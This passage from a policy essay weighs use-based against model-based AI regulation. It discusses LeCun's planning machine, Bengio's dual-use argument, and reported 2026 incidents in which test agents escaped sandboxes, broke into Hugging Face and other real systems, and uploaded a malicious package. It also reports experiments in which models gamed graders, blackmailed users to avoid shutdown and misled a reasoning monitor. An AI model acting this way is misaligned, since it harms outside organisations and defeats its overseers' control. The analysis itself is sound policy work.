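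A rule aimed at the model itself has to ignore these differences. The features that stay the same across uses are mostly technical, such as the model's size or training computation, and Wang and colleagues conclude that rules built on such features are broad in scope but shallow in substance.

Wang and colleagues also argue that task-specific systems are easier to test than general-purpose models. A good test of a task-specific system has a clear target, covers the situations in which people will use the system, and gives other testers the same result. This is feasible for a CV sorter, because an evaluator can run past applications through it and compare the scores of men and women with the same qualifications. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its behaviour can change markedly when a customer fine-tunes it or just words the instructions differently. Wang and colleagues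 criticise California's SB 1047 because developers would have had to judge a model's potential for harm without knowing the setting in which it would be used.

The argument is weaker for a few specific dangers. A test of a model can show reasonably well whether it will give usable instructions for a nerve agent, because that doesn't depend much on whether the customer is a school or a bank.

Rules on uses are also harder to dodge. An employer cannot easily stop hiring people to avoid a rule on AI in hiring, but a developer could avoid a rule based on training computation by getting the same ability out of less of it. Something similar happened when the EU regulated genetically modified crops according to the technique that produced them, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, and got similar commercial traits without falling under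 the law. Wang and colleagues note that those crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or more so.

Wang and colleagues do not rule out technical rules altogether. They would accept them as a last resort, on three conditions:

1. Regulating the use or its consequences is demonstrably impractical.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

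The ranking tool fails the first condition, since regulating its use is practical. The case of the stranger who runs a model at home probably meets it. Whether it meets the other two conditions depends on how much the model adds to what he could find elsewhere.

Even then they would look beyond AI companies. In their example of a biological weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as an idea. Governments can require sellers to screen orders and researchers to hold licences. In the stranger's case, they could control the chemicals he has to buy. These barriers help only if AI doesn't suggest a way round them, such as a recipe that needs nothing restricted.

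### Whether it is cheaper

LeCun and Ng expect a law on uses to leave more room for innovation than a law on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think a law on uses can cost more, because it reaches every organisation that uses AI. They count only five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, and would rather regulate the firms themselves than their models or the uses of AI.

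One example is Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators were seriously considering until mid-March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and business users write risk-management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan, insurance or schooling. At least a dozen states have had proposals based on the same framework.

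The problem was the word "decision", which included small choices leading up to the final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that advertising a job on social media could therefore have required an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, and that perhaps asking a language model to help draft the job description could have required one too. The employer in their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but the supermarket chain would not have been exempt.

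The rule would hurt developers too, even if it gave them no duties. A company may not buy a model if it has to answer questions about it that would puzzle an AI researcher. Another might send every proposal to use AI to head office. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic gains from a general-purpose technology come largely from its spread through the economy, which is easier when many people are free to experiment.

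Better drafting can deal with much of this. Colorado's new statute excludes advertising and covers only technology that processes personal data to help make decisions about individuals. Drafting a job description doesn't involve that, so neither of the Texas examples would trigger the statute's duties. It also doesn't require impact assessments. In return, Colorado gave up some protection, because telling an applicant that software ranked her does not make the ranking fair.

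Some exclusions also make a rule easier to evade. Colorado excludes chatbots that nobody markets or intends for consequential decisions, provided their terms of use forbid that use. If a manager pastes 50 CVs into one, the supermarket could cite those terms to argue that the statute does not apply. The attorney general could reply that the manager plainly intended the chatbot for a hiring decision. The wording seems to favour the attorney general, but a court will have to settle the question.

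Nobody has good figures on cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan reason from the text of a bill that never passed, and Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost businesses. His complaint is fair, though he represents the businesses that would pay. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that assessments might be reasonable when a bank or an insurer uses AI to decide on loans or claims. They object to relying on such rules for frontier AI, so they are closer to Wang and colleagues than you would guess from the titles of the two papers.

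### Uses that nobody listed

A list of uses works if the legislator can think of them. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that nobody can count the ways people might use ChatGPT. The same system could serve health care one day and space exploration the next. He compared regulating each use to a losing game of whac-a-mole, though he was speaking only of the more extreme risks.

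The EU has already had to add to its list of banned practices. The eight it banned in February 2025 did not include AI systems that undress people in photographs, which it banned 22 months later. The new ban fits awkwardly in a list of uses because it prohibits systems that generate such images, which comes close to regulating what a product can do. Wang and colleagues treat filters on image generators as a technical rule, and they think these images may justify one.

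Legislators can reduce the problem by describing the harm instead of the tool. The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews applies whether a person or a model wrote them, so it needs no amendment when a better model comes out. The FTC pursues the people behind the reviews. The model's developer could hardly tell a spammer from an honest customer who wants help with a review. A legislature can also let a regulator extend the list of covered uses, as the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to do within the eight areas of Annex III.

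Testing models in advance is limited by the same lack of foresight. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that certifying an agent before release would mean predicting every tool and setting it will encounter, including tools that do not exist yet. It proposes evaluating agents continuously in real use, modelled on the rules for people who drive, practise medicine or run critical infrastructure. This is a good argument for supervising a hospital's or a bank's agents while they work, but it assumes that somebody is there to supervise them and that the first serious mistake will be small enough to learn from.

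Harm that occurs before anyone has put a model to its intended use is the hardest for a rule on uses to cover. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, no customer was using it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines whether the Act's reporting duty for AI systems would cover such an event. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the legal sense, and no public evidence points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining ground is serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects. On this reading, nobody would have had to report the break-in under the rules for systems. LawAI adds that the Commission has recognised the mismatch and tried to work around it in its guidelines on models.

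Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if a model learns during training to deceive, its users can seldom detect this and may be the people it deceives. A duty on the user does no good in that case. The weight of this argument depends on whether models really behave that way.

### A checklist

A use-based rule is likely to work well when the legislator can answer yes to most of these questions:

- Can the regulator find the organisation that uses the system, and does that organisation have something to lose? An employer, a hospital and a police force all pass.
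- Does the maker of the product know its purpose early enough to test for the relevant mistakes?
- Will the person harmed find out, if necessary because the law forces someone to tell her?
- Can somebody put the harm right? A supermarket can reconsider an application, and a bank can reverse a refusal.
- Is there already an agency that understands the activity?

The answers to these questions are favorable for discrimination in hiring and lending, faulty diagnostic products, intrusive face recognition and fake reviews. For some of these harms, the answer to the third question is favorable only with the duty to disclose.

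The following are signs that the rule is failing:

- Investigators trace a serious harm and find only a private individual at the end of the chain, or nobody at all.
- Companies avoid the rule by changing their terms of use while customers carry on as before.
- Deployers fill in forms about a model by copying whatever its maker told them.
- The regulator receives thousands of assessments of job advertisements and hardly any of the systems that reject people.
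- Legislators keep adding uses to the list after the damage has become public.
- Serious incidents happen during training, testing or internal use, and no one has a duty to report them.
- The starting date keeps moving.

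## Checking whether a model is a controllable tool

A use-based rule does not regulate the model itself, which is reasonable if the view of AI as a tool is right. That view combines three claims, and one can be true of a system while the others are false.

### Three claims and a test for each

1. The system has no aims of its own.
2. Its makers can keep it within limits.
3. Whoever deploys it decides what it does.

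A spreadsheet satisfies all three. A guard dog has aims of its own, although a good handler can keep it within limits. A landmine has no aims, but the soldier who lays it doesn't decide who will step on it.

Testers can check whether a model has aims by changing its instructions and seeing whether its behaviour changes with them. A system that keeps pursuing something nobody asked for, whatever its instructions, has an aim in the only sense a legislator needs, even if it isn't conscious. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio treats debates about consciousness and "true" intelligence as a distraction from what a system can do and what goals it has. Asking the model about its aims proves little, because its account of itself may be wrong.

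To test whether a system stays within its limits, its makers first write down what it must not do. Outsiders then try to make it do those things and count how often they succeed. They should include tasks that are hard to finish without breaking a rule, because good behaviour on easy tasks is weak evidence that the limits will hold. Bengio explains why with a system that has a goal G and a safety specification S, which describes only approximately what is unacceptable. The system causes no trouble if it can easily reach G within S, but if it can't, it is likely to find a reading of S that fits the wording and defeats the purpose.

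To test who decides an outcome, an evaluator can check whether the deployer chose it or could have foreseen it from her own instructions and the maker's warnings. The evaluator can then run the task again with different instructions. If the outcome hardly changes, the deployer was not really deciding it.

LeCun's rule depends on different claims at different points in the chain.

| Point | Claim the rule needs most | Reason |
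|---|---|---|
| Research | None | A published method does nothing until someone builds a system with it |
| Training | The makers' limits hold | The model may already act in practice tasks, and it has no users |
| Testing and internal use | The makers' limits hold | Only the developer is there to stop it |
| Release on the developer's servers | The makers' limits hold and the deployer decides | Developer and customer share control |
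| Release of open weights | The deployer decides | Users can remove the makers' limits |
| Application and use | The deployer decides | The law holds the product maker or the user responsible |

LeCun's exemption for research would still hold even if the tool view were entirely false. His exemption for training and testing depends on much more of that view, because no user is responsible if the makers' limits fail. If the system had an aim of its own, it would cause trouble at every stage after research, since that aim could conflict with both the limits and the instructions. A model that passed all three tests could still do harm, because it would also follow a murderer's instructions.

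Suppose the supermarket replaces its ranking tool with an agent, and a manager tells it to fill 30 cashier jobs by Friday. The agent breaks into a rival's staff records to find people to recruit. The manager didn't choose the break-in and had no reason to expect it, so no user's choice explains the harm. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht expects such cases to become common as agents gain autonomy. Some agents will go rogue, some will work for several people at once, and some will have such vague instructions that the agents hardly represent anyone.

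The rival would still have somebody to sue. Dog owners often have to pay for bites they never ordered, and a legislature could make the supermarket liable in the same way. But the supermarket would then be liable because the agent was its own. The original reason for regulating the user instead of the developer, that the user decides what happens, would no longer apply.

### LeCun's planning machine

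LeCun's confidence that makers can control AI rests on a particular kind of machine. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a system that works out the likely results of its actions before it acts. It goes through these steps:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a series of actions.
3. A world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts the state that would follow each action.
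4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number. The worse the state, the higher the number.
5. The actor changes the series of actions until it finds one with the lowest total cost.
6. The machine carries out the first action or the first few, looks at the world again and starts over.

In symbols, the machine starts in state s₀ and chooses actions a₀, a₁, … to make the total F as small as possible:

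F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Pred is the world model and C is the cost. Control engineers have used this kind of planning, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the machine learns its world model and part of its cost from experience. The designers fix the rest of the cost, which he calls the intrinsic cost. He says later training must not alter it, because the machine's behaviour could then drift in a bad direction.

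In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) described a machine with two kinds of objectives. A task objective measures how far the machine is from its goal. Guardrail objectives, which nobody can change, add a penalty for dangerous states. The machine applies the guardrails to every step of a plan, and LeCun concludes that they can make it "safe by construction".

For example, a hospital robot has to deliver a tray while a patient is standing in the corridor. The task penalty is the delivery time in seconds, and the guardrail adds 100 to it if the robot comes within half a metre of a person.

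| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight past the patient | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Use the side corridor | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Wait until the patient has gone | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The robot takes the side corridor without anyone having to program that detour. An impatient porter can't talk it into going the other way, because his words don't change the penalty. This is an advantage over a language model, whose refusals are learned from examples and which a cleverly worded request can bypass.

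Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the patient will step aside. The predicted guardrail cost of going straight then falls to 0 and the total to 20, so the robot goes straight and hits him, even though the guardrail worked as its designers intended.

The cost function can also be wrong. Suppose the side corridor contains a drip stand, with a tube running to a patient a metre away. The world model correctly predicts that the robot will pull the tube out. But the designers only thought to penalise collisions with people, so the total cost stays at 35 and the robot takes the side corridor.

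Uncertainty makes the choice harder. If the world model gives a 90% chance that the patient will step aside, the average guardrail cost of going straight is 10 and the total is 30, which is lower than the total for the side corridor. In LeCun's slides, the machine can also plan for the worst case. Going straight then costs 120 again, and the patient is safe. But someone could always step out of a doorway, so a robot that plans only for the worst case may never deliver the tray.

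When a planner compares only three plans, a prediction error is unlikely to make it choose a dangerous one. The risk is greater when it compares millions, because a dangerous plan will rank at the top if the world model's errors give it a low cost. LeCun's slides include "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve. His lecture therefore doesn't support an unqualified claim of safety, since the machine is safe only to the extent that its predictions are accurate and its cost function is complete.

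### Weights, habits and subgoals

The design in the 2022 paper weakens the guardrails further. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of terms that the designers fix, but another module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task. If it cut the weight of the robot's guardrail to a tenth, the cost of going straight would fall to 30, and the robot would choose to do so. LeCun calls the guardrails immutable in the slides, which may mean that he now wants to fix their weights as well.

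The machine can also act from habit. Planning is slow, so it trains a faster module to imitate plans it has already worked out. When it uses this module, it acts without consulting the world model or the cost. A robot that learned a habit in an empty corridor could then run into a patient, because nothing checks its actions against the guardrail.

The design also changes what it means to call AI a tool. LeCun wrote that "intrinsic objectives" would drive the machine's behaviour, including curiosity and a drive to influence the world. In early 2025 he told the World Economic Forum that systems able to predict and plan in this way might make real agents possible. Such a machine has aims, which LeCun says people will design, so the case for calling it a tool rests almost entirely on its makers' ability to set limits.

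It would also form subgoals that nobody gave it. In one of LeCun's examples, a system plans a journey from his New York University office to Paris. The higher level of the planner sets the subgoal of reaching the airport, and the lower level works out how to get down to the street and find a taxi. Those subgoals are harmless, but *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's warning that an AI could derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if no one had bad intentions. LeCun wants guardrails at every level for this reason. They would stop a harmful subgoal if the designers had thought of the harm and the world model predicted it.

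LeCun thinks society already knows how to write such objectives for people and for "superhuman entities", which his slides call "law making". Bengio uses the same comparison to argue the opposite, because companies find loopholes in laws and then find more when legislators patch them. A machine cleverer than the best legal team would find loopholes faster, and people might not get many chances to fix the wording. The drip tube is a small loophole that a hospital would close after one accident, but the comparison with law is reassuring only where the first accident is bearable.

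### From a future design to today's agents

Even a perfect version of this machine would not show that language models are controllable. LeCun wrote in his own lecture slides that such models "are not controllable" and that nobody could fix this without a major redesign. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he also called for systems that are safe by design rather than through fine-tuning, the method used for language models.

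The slides support this with a short calculation. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, the probability of staying on course is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000.

The calculation is a poor guide to the limits of what models can do, because it assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Yet in the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, agents pursued a single task for between 10 and 34 hours. The calculation is more useful as a warning about safety, because an agent can't undo some errors, such as a break-in, the way it can rewrite a faulty line of code.

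LeCun sounded more relaxed about language models in Seoul in October 2026. According to 박, he said that makers can fine-tune these models, too, not to give dangerous answers, and that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated.

The two positions can be reconciled, because fine-tuning may make dangerous answers rare enough to tolerate in a weak system without guaranteeing that they never occur. But safety then depends on a low failure rate, which someone has to measure, instead of a design that rules out failures. A model that crossed a line once in 10,000 tasks and carried out a million tasks a day would cross it 100 times a day.

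The remark is also about a model's answers, not the actions it takes as an agent. A model might refuse to answer any question about breaking into a computer and still break into one while trying to finish a task. LeCun's exception for software also includes the field in which the agents of 2026 caused trouble.

A legislator therefore can't use the planning machine to justify a rule for the agents that companies run now. The planning machine could justify lighter duties for a future system whose guardrails had passed hard tests. Until then, legislators need evidence about current models to justify the exemption for their developers.

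### The comparison with jets

In Seoul LeCun also said that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided there are appropriate safety standards. Jets are a strange example for an opponent of rules on development, because an aviation authority must certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The engine needs a separate certificate, and its maker has to put it through set tests, including tests for bird strikes and the loss of a fan blade, regardless of where airlines choose to fly.

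An aircraft engine is like a general-purpose model in that different aircraft can use it and its maker doesn't choose the routes. Inspecting the motor may not show whether Ng's blender is safe, but aviation authorities inspect engines as well as aircraft because an engine that breaks up is dangerous on any route.

The comparison with jet engines supports LeCun's exemption for research, since nobody needs a certificate to study combustion or publish a paper about turbine blades. It also raises a difficulty for his opponents, because engineers know what an engine is for and agree on how to test it, but nobody has an equivalent of the bird-strike test that covers everything a language model might do.

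That difficulty doesn't justify an exemption for release. An airliner that no one knew how to test would stay on the ground, and even an experimental aircraft needs permission for a test flight. LeCun also concedes a good deal with his proviso about safety standards, since in aviation those standards bind the manufacturer. In 2023 he had likened AI to aviation before modern aircraft existed, when rules would have been premature. That is hard to reconcile with comparing AI to jets that already carry passengers. The jet comparison supports placing a duty on developers before release, while leaving research free.

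### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the real systems of outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic have investigated their cases at length.

OpenAI reported one incident, the break-in at Hugging Face in July. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally, which accounted for most of the activity. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack, and had placed the models in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and from its other systems. The agents unexpectedly began sending one another messages, got past the isolation, and broke into both OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face.

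OpenAI called these actions "unintended" and a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. It drew lessons for security and for alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). One lesson concerns reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the things that need explaining. The company said the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

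*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported a breach to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. Observers called the incident the first real case of an AI escaping its makers' control, which researchers had long feared.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* nine days later, and found a fourth incident in August. That incident had happened in January, so nobody at Anthropic had known of it for about seven months. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

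The four incidents involved seven test runs and four Claude models. The instructions for each test said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

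The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate problem with Mythos 5. AISI had given the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

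| Tests | Isolation from the internet | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Intended, but the models got past it | One incident, two models |
| Anthropic | Intended, but never in place | Four incidents, seven runs, four models |
| UK AISI | Not intended | Nine of 43 runs, one model |

### Leaky sandboxes or reckless models

LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable". In his view, the agents had done what people asked, and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" because many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

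Much of the evidence supports him. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence where it needed several. The instructions didn't tell the models which systems were off limits. The company also found that every model was still trying to solve its assigned exercise, had no further goals, and didn't try to hide what it was doing.

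Anthropic's explanation was at first similar to LeCun's. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It later withdrew that explanation and now reports two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which discounted evidence that the surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

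The investigators reached their conclusion by rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. This is close to testing whether a deployer decides what a system does, and the results differed between models.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company. It treated the company as part of the exercise because the fictional target had the same name. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
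- An internal research model stopped its attack once it had worked out that its surroundings were real. In most of the reruns, though, it carried on.
- Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when the investigators made it clearer that the surroundings were real, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The investigators also showed the outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the earlier context. Those copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. The outputs contained evidence that the systems were real, but the model working on the task interpreted it in a way that let the task continue.

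The agents did as people asked only in part. In Reed and colleagues' terms, people set the goal and the models found the means. Nobody had asked the models to attack strangers, and the goal does not excuse the attacks, just as a job would not excuse a contractor who broke into the neighbour's house to finish it on time.

LeCun's explanation fits Anthropic's four incidents best, because someone had left the models a way out. It fits OpenAI's less well, because Anthropic describes OpenAI's sandbox as sealed and says the models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability. A better sandbox might have held, but the models found the vulnerability themselves. The AISI tests involved no leak, because the testers had allowed internet access. The model could still have stayed within the exercise, and in 34 of 43 runs it apparently did.

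Both sides stand to gain if their explanation is accepted. LeCun's company is working on an alternative to language models, and he has long opposed rules on development. Anthropic is judging its own products, and evidence that models are misaligned would strengthen the case for the coordinated limits it supports on the pace of AI development. But Anthropic's account includes embarrassing admissions, and the company has agreed to let the outside evaluator METR investigate.

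LeCun's explanation also creates a problem for the proposal in his own 2024 slides to solve alignment by trial and error and "testing in sand-boxed systems". If leading laboratories can't build a reliable sandbox, that method isn't safe yet either.

Under either explanation, the fault came before any application existed, which matters to a legislator choosing what to regulate. LeCun's explanation implies that the laboratory or its testing partner built a bad sandbox, and Anthropic's adds that the laboratory had trained a reckless model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who shares LeCun's view that the incidents were preventable, called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of OpenAI management". A use-based rule could cover such incidents if it counted a test as a use and the laboratory as its own deployer. But the law would then apply inside the laboratory during development,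 which LeCun's exemption was meant to prevent.

### How well the three claims hold up

The real incidents are mostly consistent with the claim that models have no aims of their own. In his slides, LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and nothing in Anthropic's findings contradicts him.

Experiments are less favourable to the view of AI as a tool. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks where cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tried very hard to get high scores. It broke out of a simulated sandbox, was willing to tamper with the mechanism that scored it, and would give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of the company's public models.

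No user asks a model to care about its score. That aim came from faults in the training, which a developer can also introduce by accident. During a freeze on changes in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. The company suspects that flaws it failed to catch contributed to its incidents, though it has found no single cause.

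Anthropic has also reported simulations in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and others in which agents secretly changed code. Researchers designed these simulations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it does.

Whether makers can keep a model within limits depends on which limits are meant. Anthropic had not learned from its pre-release checks that a fault this serious was present. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but a 30% failure rate would be unacceptable in an aircraft. The figures are uncertain because the newer models stated in their output that the environment was simulated before they did anything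 harmful.

Limits outside the model did better. Anthropic found that the filters it puts on a public model would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. Its new live monitors also catch the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

This evidence supports LeCun's confidence in good engineering, but it fits badly with his support for open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters and monitors, leaving the model's own behaviour as the main safeguard.

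Whether the deployer decides what a model does also varies from model to model. Better instructions would probably have restrained Opus 4.7. Anthropic now tells its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the model may find that the second statement is false. Instructions like these give a deployer real influence, but a deployer who had bought Mythos 5 without its filters could not safely have assumed that good instructions would be enough. She could have found that out only by testing that particular model.

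### Building a tool and showing that it is one

Bengio's answer to the tool view starts from the premise that whether an AI is a controllable tool depends on the particular model. He thinks engineers have to build this property into a system and then demonstrate it. At present they design how a model learns, and what it learns is so complex and opaque that hidden intentions are hard to rule out. He writes that people who tell him not to worry cannot offer a method for demonstrably controlling even today's advanced systems. He puts the burden of proof on them because the possible damage is so great.

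In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI. One part of it generates theories that could explain the available data. Another part uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer. The system is non-agentic, meaning it pursues no goal in the world and takes no actions. A doctor could ask it how likely a drug is to damage a patient's liver, but would still have to decide whether to prescribe the drug.

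Despite their public disagreement, Bengio and LeCun both propose designs that rely on a model of how the world works. LeCun's design also has an actor that searches for the plan that best meets its objectives. Bengio's Scientist AI leaves out the actor. TechRadar's *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI* reports that he regards autonomous agents as the most dangerous path. In the hospital corridor, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of a collision but would not drive the robot.

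Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and the operator would block the action if that probability was too high. As with LeCun's cost module, an estimate that is too low would let a harmful action through. Because the system is meant to report its uncertainty, it should at least give a cautious estimate where its theories conflict. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning shows why the guardrail would need to assess the facts independently of what the agent writes about them.

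Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and carries out each answer. Building the system without the ability to act therefore gives little protection if anyone can download it and add such a program. Many customers also want software that does the work for them, and they may choose a competitor's agent over a system that only answers questions.

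Scientist AI began as a research plan, and neither a plan nor LeCun's diagrams can establish that a finished system is a tool. To show that, the developer would still have to test the system on hard tasks, including some that it can't complete honestly, and have outside testers try to turn it into an agent.

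## Judging whether general capability is itself a hazard

A model that always followed its instructions would still follow those of a murderer, and Yoshua Bengio thinks this is reason enough to place duties on developers.

### Bengio's argument

Bengio set out most of the argument in his testimony to the US Senate in July 2023 and a written statement to the Senate that December. The argument has five steps.

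1. Intellectual capability can serve any goal. In July, Bengio separated what a system is trying to achieve from how good it is at achieving it, just as a contract is separate from the skill of the firm that carries it out. To get disinformation from a model that summarises reports, someone only has to change the instructions, and can do so in plain English.
2. The possible harm grows with the capability. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, added that a system need not surpass people at everything to be dangerous. It would be enough if it could design a lethal virus that spreads easily.
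3. Nobody can identify or deter everyone who would misuse such a system.
4. Users can undo the safeguards, and nobody can recall released weights. Bengio's example is Meta's Llama 2, whose protections came off with little effort and a few hundred dollars.
5. The developer is therefore the last party able to prevent the misuse, and has to act before release.

Bengio's argument needs both steps 3 and 5, though he does not put them so bluntly. Without them, the law could wait and punish the user. He comes closest to stating them when he warns that terrorists could download the most capable models, and that nobody would know where all the copies were or what people were doing with them. He concluded that a regulator, not a company's chief executive, should decide whether a powerful frontier model becomes open source. He would also require developers to show that a potentially dangerous system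 is safe before fully training it and before deploying it, much as drug companies must with new medicines. He was still asking for proof at both stages when he spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, also supports step 4. Websites that host models can take down a dangerous one, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Step 5 is too strong, though. The developer of an open-weight model is the last party who can change what everyone downloads, but a company that sells synthetic DNA may still be able to refuse a terrorist's order. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also act after release.

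In July 2023 Bengio listed four places to intervene, a wider range than step 5 suggests: who has access to a system, whether its behaviour matches what people intend, how capable it is, and what it can do in the world. On access, he compared powerful AI to passenger jets, which very few people are allowed to fly. That would mean licensing some users as well as placing duties on developers.

### Obedience to a malicious user

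The first scenario for major harm in Bengio's July testimony was a person using AI as "an intentionally harmful tool". The AI in this scenario behaves as the tool view predicts.

Suppose someone asking a chatbot about chemistry is one of the rare people who want to make a nerve agent. A model that does what its user directs will help him unless its developer has trained it to refuse or put a filter in front of it. The more completely users direct a model, the more preventing such misuse depends on the limits its developer has set.

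LeCun could reply that competent developers will set those limits without a law. Many do, and this is a reasonable answer for a hosted model as long as people can't get around the limits. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A law would also matter most for the companies that set no limits.

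### What export-control law means by dual-use

Bengio wrote that greater capability will probably bring greater harm "because AI is dual-use", a term with a legal history. His argument needs more than the observation that people can misuse AI. People can also use kitchen knives to kill, yet nobody asks knife makers to prove in advance that knives are safe.

Governments use the term "dual-use" mainly for goods that they don't want to reach the wrong buyers abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (Export Administration Regulations) defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as terrorist, military or weapons of mass destruction applications. The EU's definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers items, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes.

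These definitions would cover so many things that the label alone does not tell an exporter whether she needs a licence, so she has to consult a list. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* gives the ten categories on the American list, which include microorganisms and toxins, computers, and information security. The EU also requires authorisation for an unlisted dual-use item if someone intends it for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. An exporter who applies has to name the item, the country, the buyer and the purpose.

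A general-purpose model fits this system badly, for several reasons:

- An inspector can compare a pump with its description on the list, but nobody has a full description of what a new model can do.
- The exporter of a pump can say who is buying it and why. A developer with hundreds of millions of users cannot.
- Customs officers can stop a crate at the border. A person abroad can use a hosted model without receiving a copy of it, and can copy downloaded weights as often as he likes.
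- Export controls are aimed at foreign buyers, but a malicious user may live down the road from the laboratory.

Opponents of developer duties object that every general technology is dual-use, including Ng's electric motor. They are right, but governments control the particular computers, chemicals and microbes that worry them, rather than all or none. Bengio proposed something similar for AI, with looser rules for systems trained with little computation. Legislators need a way to tell which capabilities to control.

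### Four criteria, tried on three older technologies

Four questions help to decide whether a capability is hazardous enough to control at its source:

1. How much does it add to what a person could already do?
2. How severe is the worst realistic use?
3. Does defence gain as much as attack, and as quickly?
4. Can anyone intercept the harm at the point of use?

A legislator should consider the answers together rather than add them up as separate scores. A terrible worst case doesn't justify controlling a technology that makes it no more likely, and shops can be left to deal with a technology that makes shoplifting much easier. The case for controlling a technology at its source is strongest when it contributes a lot to a severe harm that defenders can neither match nor intercept.

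A search engine easily passes this test. It made information far easier to find than in a library, but almost everyone has had one for decades, and researchers who measure what AI adds normally compare it with internet access alone. Doctors and detectives use the same search engine as a poisoner. It can lead him to a published paper, but he still has to understand the paper, buy the materials and do the work.

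Encryption software adds a great deal to what people can do, because it lets them exchange messages that even a government may be unable to read. Its worst use is hiding the planning of a serious crime, such as a bombing. But banks, hospitals and ordinary households depend on encryption every day, so it helps defence much more than attack. Police who can't read the messages may still find the bomb. By these criteria, ordinary encryption isn't hazardous enough to control at its source. Information security has its own category on the export list, but that shows only that a government once worried about it.

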